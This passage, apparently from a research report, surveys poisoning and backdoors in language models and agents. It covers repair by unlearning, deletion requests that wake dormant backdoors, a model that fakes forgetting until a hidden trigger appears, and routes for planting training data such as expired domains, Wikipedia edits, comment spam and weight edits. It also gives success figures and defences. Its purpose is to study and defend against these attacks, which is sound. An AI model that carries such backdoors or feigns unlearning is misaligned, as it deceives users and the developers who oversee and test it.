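The method does need the trigger, or a good estimate of it. Chapagain and colleagues first used the clustering filter CUBE to find suspicious training examples, then looked for words, phrases or sentence structures that were unusually common among them. The method is therefore meant for triggers the developer does not know in advance, but it can work only if CUBE finds enough of the poison. CUBE can also flag many clean examples, and the researchers did not measure its accuracy in their experiments, or how much better their method would do with the exact trigger.

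The experiments covered five models, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 45 settings. The models were BERT, DistilBERT and 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. The main measure was the difference in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and one retrained without poison.

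The new method had the smallest difference in 30 of the 45 settings. Its clearest advantage was on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, where LLaMA-2 came within 0.4 percentage points of the retrained model. The best alternative, negative preference optimisation, was 12.1 points away on average, but its results varied greatly between runs.

The worst failure also involved the sentence-structure trigger. On news articles, the repaired Mistral model classified 46.8% of triggered texts correctly, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model, and it still gave the attacker's label to 69.1% of the texts from other classes. The best alternative did no better. This failure matters far more than most of the method's wins, many of which were by less than one point.

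All these tasks had a short list of possible answers, but the same kind of problem can occur in open-ended text. For example, gradient ascent replaced false facts about famous people with different false facts. Training a chatbot to respond the same way with and without a trigger is a plausible remedy, but a developer who estimates the trigger badly might teach the model to ignore a phrase that users need it to respond to.

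### How attackers can exploit unlearning

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so it gives attackers another opportunity to influence them. The simplest abuse wastes the developer's money. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, studied an unlearning method that makes quick approximate updates and retrains from scratch when the accumulated error becomes too large. It showed that users could contribute data that makes this error build up quickly when deleted. In one setting, the number of deletions before retraining fell from about 132 to 8. The models were simple classifiers, but any system that sometimes falls back on expensive retraining should limit how often users can trigger it.

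Deletion requests can also activate a backdoor. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes attacks on image classifiers in which the backdoor is weak or dormant after training because other examples in the training data counteract it. When the developer deletes some of those examples at the attacker's request, the backdoor becomes effective. In the paper's own version, the deleted images are ordinary clean ones, so inspecting the request reveals nothing suspicious.

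Retraining from scratch does not reliably stop this kind of attack. If the deleted examples counteracted the poison, a model retrained without them learns from the poison with nothing to offset it. As in corrective unlearning, the problem is the poison that remains in the data.

A company that accepts deletion requests should therefore treat each round of unlearning as a new round of training. It should repeat its safety tests and its searches for triggers on the updated model, because earlier results are weak evidence of how the model behaves after the deletion. It could also keep the previous version and check whether a group of related accounts has requested deletions that together change the model's behaviour. The company can do all of this without refusing legitimate requests.

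The danger is different when someone else does the unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest supplier can release a language model that appears to have forgotten certain material but produces it again when a hidden trigger is present. The model passes the usual unlearning tests because they do not contain the trigger. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the whole unlearning process, so the risk is to people who download models, not to developers who do their own unlearning.

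A buyer cannot confirm that a model has forgotten dangerous material by asking the model about it. Where possible, the buyer should get the original model from a trusted source and do the unlearning independently. Otherwise, the buyer should trust the supplier's claim that the material has been forgotten no more than they trust the supplier.

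## Checking where data came from and limiting what a poisoned model can do

A developer can also defend against poisoned data without detecting it, by controlling who can add text to the training data and restricting what the finished model can do. Neither measure requires knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal, but each stops only certain attacks.

### How outsiders get text into training data

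*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could place examples in a training set.

One is split-view poisoning. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses without the content, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright. Everyone who uses the dataset has to download the content again, and it may have changed since the publisher collected it. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and decide what the old addresses return. At 2023 prices, $60 could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images.

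Carlini and colleagues tested whether such a small share could matter. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets and logged the visitors, without serving any poisoned data. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

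The other way, frontrunning, exploits a predictable schedule. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but training datasets use copies that its operators make twice a month. The copying program visits articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article, and edit the article just before. Editors then correct the live article, but the copy keeps the edit. The estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia is based on this method. For other languages, the same calculation gave 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Carlini and colleagues expect that account bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep real attackers well below these figures.

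Wikipedia is a small part of most pretraining datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoning through comment sections, which reaches far more of the web. Automated accounts can post the same claim under thousands of unrelated articles, as they already do in propaganda campaigns aimed at human readers. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, usually pick up the comments along with the article.

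### How much planted text survives cleaning

Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for comment sections. Working only on their own copies of the pages, they replaced the comments with poisoned ones that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran these pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

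| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages. The chance that a random page ends up in the training data with a poisoned comment is therefore

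0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

The filters accept or reject whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with an attacker's comment. The filters therefore offer protection mainly because they discard most pages, whether or not they are poisoned.

Graf and colleagues compare this with the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. At 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 through. But this count includes the 96.6% of pages that have no comments. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 pages (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), provided the crawler visits them.

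However, each comment has only about 50 tokens, less than a thirtieth of a gibberish document, so 250 comments may have much less effect than 250 such documents. Graf and colleagues also tested comments directly, by pretraining models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The lowest poison rate they tried was 0.001% of tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments for the largest model.

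They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Poison rate (share of tokens) | After pretraining | After clean supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The comments clearly influenced the base model, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. By contrast, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents became stronger with model size, so the danger from comments may depend on what the model learns from them.

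Some planted text never reaches the model. Outsiders can also put content on other people's pages through advertisements, but crawlers do not extract that text. Rewriting web pages with a language model before training removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues had planted.

These estimates come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Spam protection on websites could also block many of the comments counted as possible.

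### Which route each check closes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. If the publisher of a dataset lists a hash for every item, the user's download program can discard any item that does not match its hash. This protects against attackers who buy expired domains and replace content that was clean when the publisher collected it. Content that was already poisoned at that point will still match its hash, so the program will keep it.

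Strict checks also discard a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images in an older dataset with what its URLs returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Websites often resize or recompress images, so a hash check would have discarded 62% of the images still online. A more tolerant hash ignores such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it.

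A hash also protects nobody unless a program checks it. Two older datasets of faces came with hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs checked them. Coding agents had a similar flaw in 2026. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested plugins by the hash of a reviewed version but never verified that the code they ended up with matched it.

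Changing the timing of snapshots protects against brief edits to sites such as Wikipedia. Suppose that copying the whole site takes T hours in a random order, and that editors need Δ hours to remove a bad edit. The attacker can't predict when the program will reach the article, so the chance that it misses the bad edit is about

1 − Δ/T.

If removing an edit takes 2.5 hours and copying takes 24 hours, this is about 90%. The remaining 10% can't be compared with the 6.5% estimate for today's fixed order, because that estimate assumes the attacker's timing is unusually bad.

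The site could instead delay releasing each copy and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither measure stops an edit that looks legitimate, and both are weaker on articles that few people watch. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring an edit after editors remove it.

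Digital signatures protect data after collection. The supplier signs the dataset with a secret key, and anyone can check that nobody without the key has altered it since. This guards against a compromised server or a tampered download, but not against a dishonest supplier or a stolen key. *AI Security Incident Case*, from the security company NSFOCUS, describes an example from ordinary software. In June 2026, the operators of a worm called Miasma hijacked the publishing credentials for 32 software packages and released malicious versions with valid integrity signatures.

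Lineage records list where each document came from and how the developer processed it. They make the other defences easier to use once someone finds poison, because the developer can look up everything else from the same source and build a more complete forget set for unlearning. They do not block any poisoning route. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, notes that hashes, signatures and lineage records make a supply chain more transparent but do not establish that a model behaves safely.

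A preference for trusted sources reduces exposure to expired domains and unknown websites. It does less against comments, because a comment section on a reputable site may be open to anyone. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest that developers

- remove comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately,
- give less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, and
- compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

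Website operators could also require a login or limit how fast one visitor can post. The website software WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could block much of this route for every developer at once.

For general web text, which has no trusted original, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. Like partition and vote, this loses rare knowledge. It would also fail against automated commenting, which can place a claim on thousands of independent sites, unless the developer removed comments before counting sites.

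### Poisoned checkpoints and attacks on real supply chains

Many developers build on datasets and models that they did not make. Microsoft's security researchers warned about this in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints used in post-training can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

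Checks on training data do not detect later tampering with the model itself. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor in a finished model without retraining it. Lazarus alters fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of the network, all of which are rarely active. Because this is model poisoning and leaves the training data unchanged, a developer could verify every training document and still deploy a backdoored agent.

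A signature from the model's original maker would reveal later changes by a third party, provided the maker was honest. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has introduced signing, but that few people use it and no common standard exists for checking a model's integrity. Attackers have already uploaded model files containing malicious code to Hugging Face. SafeTensors, a safer file format, prevents that attack but not harmful behaviour stored in the weights.

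The Lazarus backdoor was a demonstration. Song (2026) reports in the Korean news article *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* that nobody had observed real misuse of the method. The experiments on comments, Wikipedia and expired domains were also demonstrations or simulations.

Criminals have attacked the supply chain of AI agents, but the documented cases involved ordinary malicious software. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake programming extension that gave attackers lasting remote access. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents. The releases stole cloud login credentials as soon as Python started. Despite the word "poisoned" in the headline, the attack did not change what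 any model had learned.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real poisoning of training data. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images, and found none that looked malicious. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the search covered only one way of poisoning data and took place in about 2022. A planted comment or web page would not leave the same signs.

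### What restrictions on the finished model can contain

A poisoned model can do only as much damage as the software around it permits. Developers mainly use three kinds of restriction:

- Least privilege gives an agent only the permissions that its task requires. An agent that summarises documents does not need to be able to delete them.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent runs commands. It can block access to the user's other files and to unknown internet addresses.
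- Confirmation makes the agent wait for a person's approval before a risky action, such as installing software or sending money.

These restrictions don't depend on why the agent issues a command. The same sandbox can stop a command that comes from a backdoor, from hidden instructions in a web page or from a mistake. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* recommends least privilege and activity monitoring against hidden instructions, and both would also help against poisoned models. Trent goes further and argues that companies should treat a coding agent as untrusted code that an adversary may be able to steer.

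The agent backdoored through pretraining illustrates how restrictions can help. Its backdoor works by running a command. If that command has to contact the attacker's server, a sandbox that blocks unknown addresses would make it fail, whatever the trigger was. A log of the attempt could also give the developer the first sign of the backdoor, and perhaps reveal the trigger.

A useful agent needs some dangerous permissions. A coding agent may have to install packages, read private code and connect to the internet, and an attacker can design a command that uses only these permissions. Asking users to confirm actions also works only if they pay attention. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will approve harmless requests for about 100 days before a malicious one appears. It is therefore better to ask rarely, and only about actions that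 are hard to undo.

Restrictions do much less when the harm is in the model's answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack that plants examples in public code so that a coding assistant recommends insecure code for certain tasks. Even a perfect sandbox would not stop the assistant from writing this code, because writing it breaks no rule. The code causes harm later, after the developer copies it into a product. Code review and automated security tests may catch the flaw, as with human-written code, but both could miss a subtle one.

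Slanted answers are even harder to contain. A chatbot can disparage a company without any permissions beyond answering questions, and a user who asks only one question has no reason to suspect a pattern. The developer can monitor answers on sensitive subjects, but has to guess which subjects an attacker would choose.

### What official guidance asks for

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on poisoned data in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI systems, but it also addresses those who publish datasets and build models. Its recommendations include

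- tracking the origin of data in a signed record that allows additions but not deletions, except where old material is no longer relevant,
- verifying hashes when downloading data, and discarding anything that does not match,
- having each person who changes a dataset sign the new version,
- checking the training database before every run, and stopping the run if the check fails, and
- considering a requirement that suppliers of data and models certify that they know of no compromised data in their products.

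The last recommendation is weaker than it may sound. A supplier can honestly certify a dataset whose poison nobody has noticed.

Other parts of the advice fit later evidence less well. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to simple backdoors. The guidance also suggests that a sudden, dramatic change in performance probably indicates an attack and a gradual one ordinary changes in the data, but this rule would miss most backdoors.

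The agencies acknowledge that their measures have limits. They warn that delayed and randomised snapshots rely on trusted people who can spot malicious edits, and that subtle edits may look valid to a human reviewer. They consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering malicious text out of web-scale data, and call this filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

NIST's AI 100-2 E2025 is a taxonomy that gives attacks and mitigations common names, so following it does not certify that a model is free of poison. Singh and colleagues consider the broader security frameworks from NIST and the international standards body ISO useful for managing risk, but argue that language models need stronger measures designed for them. They also list poisoning and excessive permissions as separate risks, as this section does, since a developer can reduce an agent's permissions without knowing whether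 its training data was clean.

The joint guidance advises that organisations without the resources to check their data should not use web-crawled datasets at all until someone has built a system for establishing which sources to trust. It asks developers who have the resources for evidence that their filters work, such as test results.
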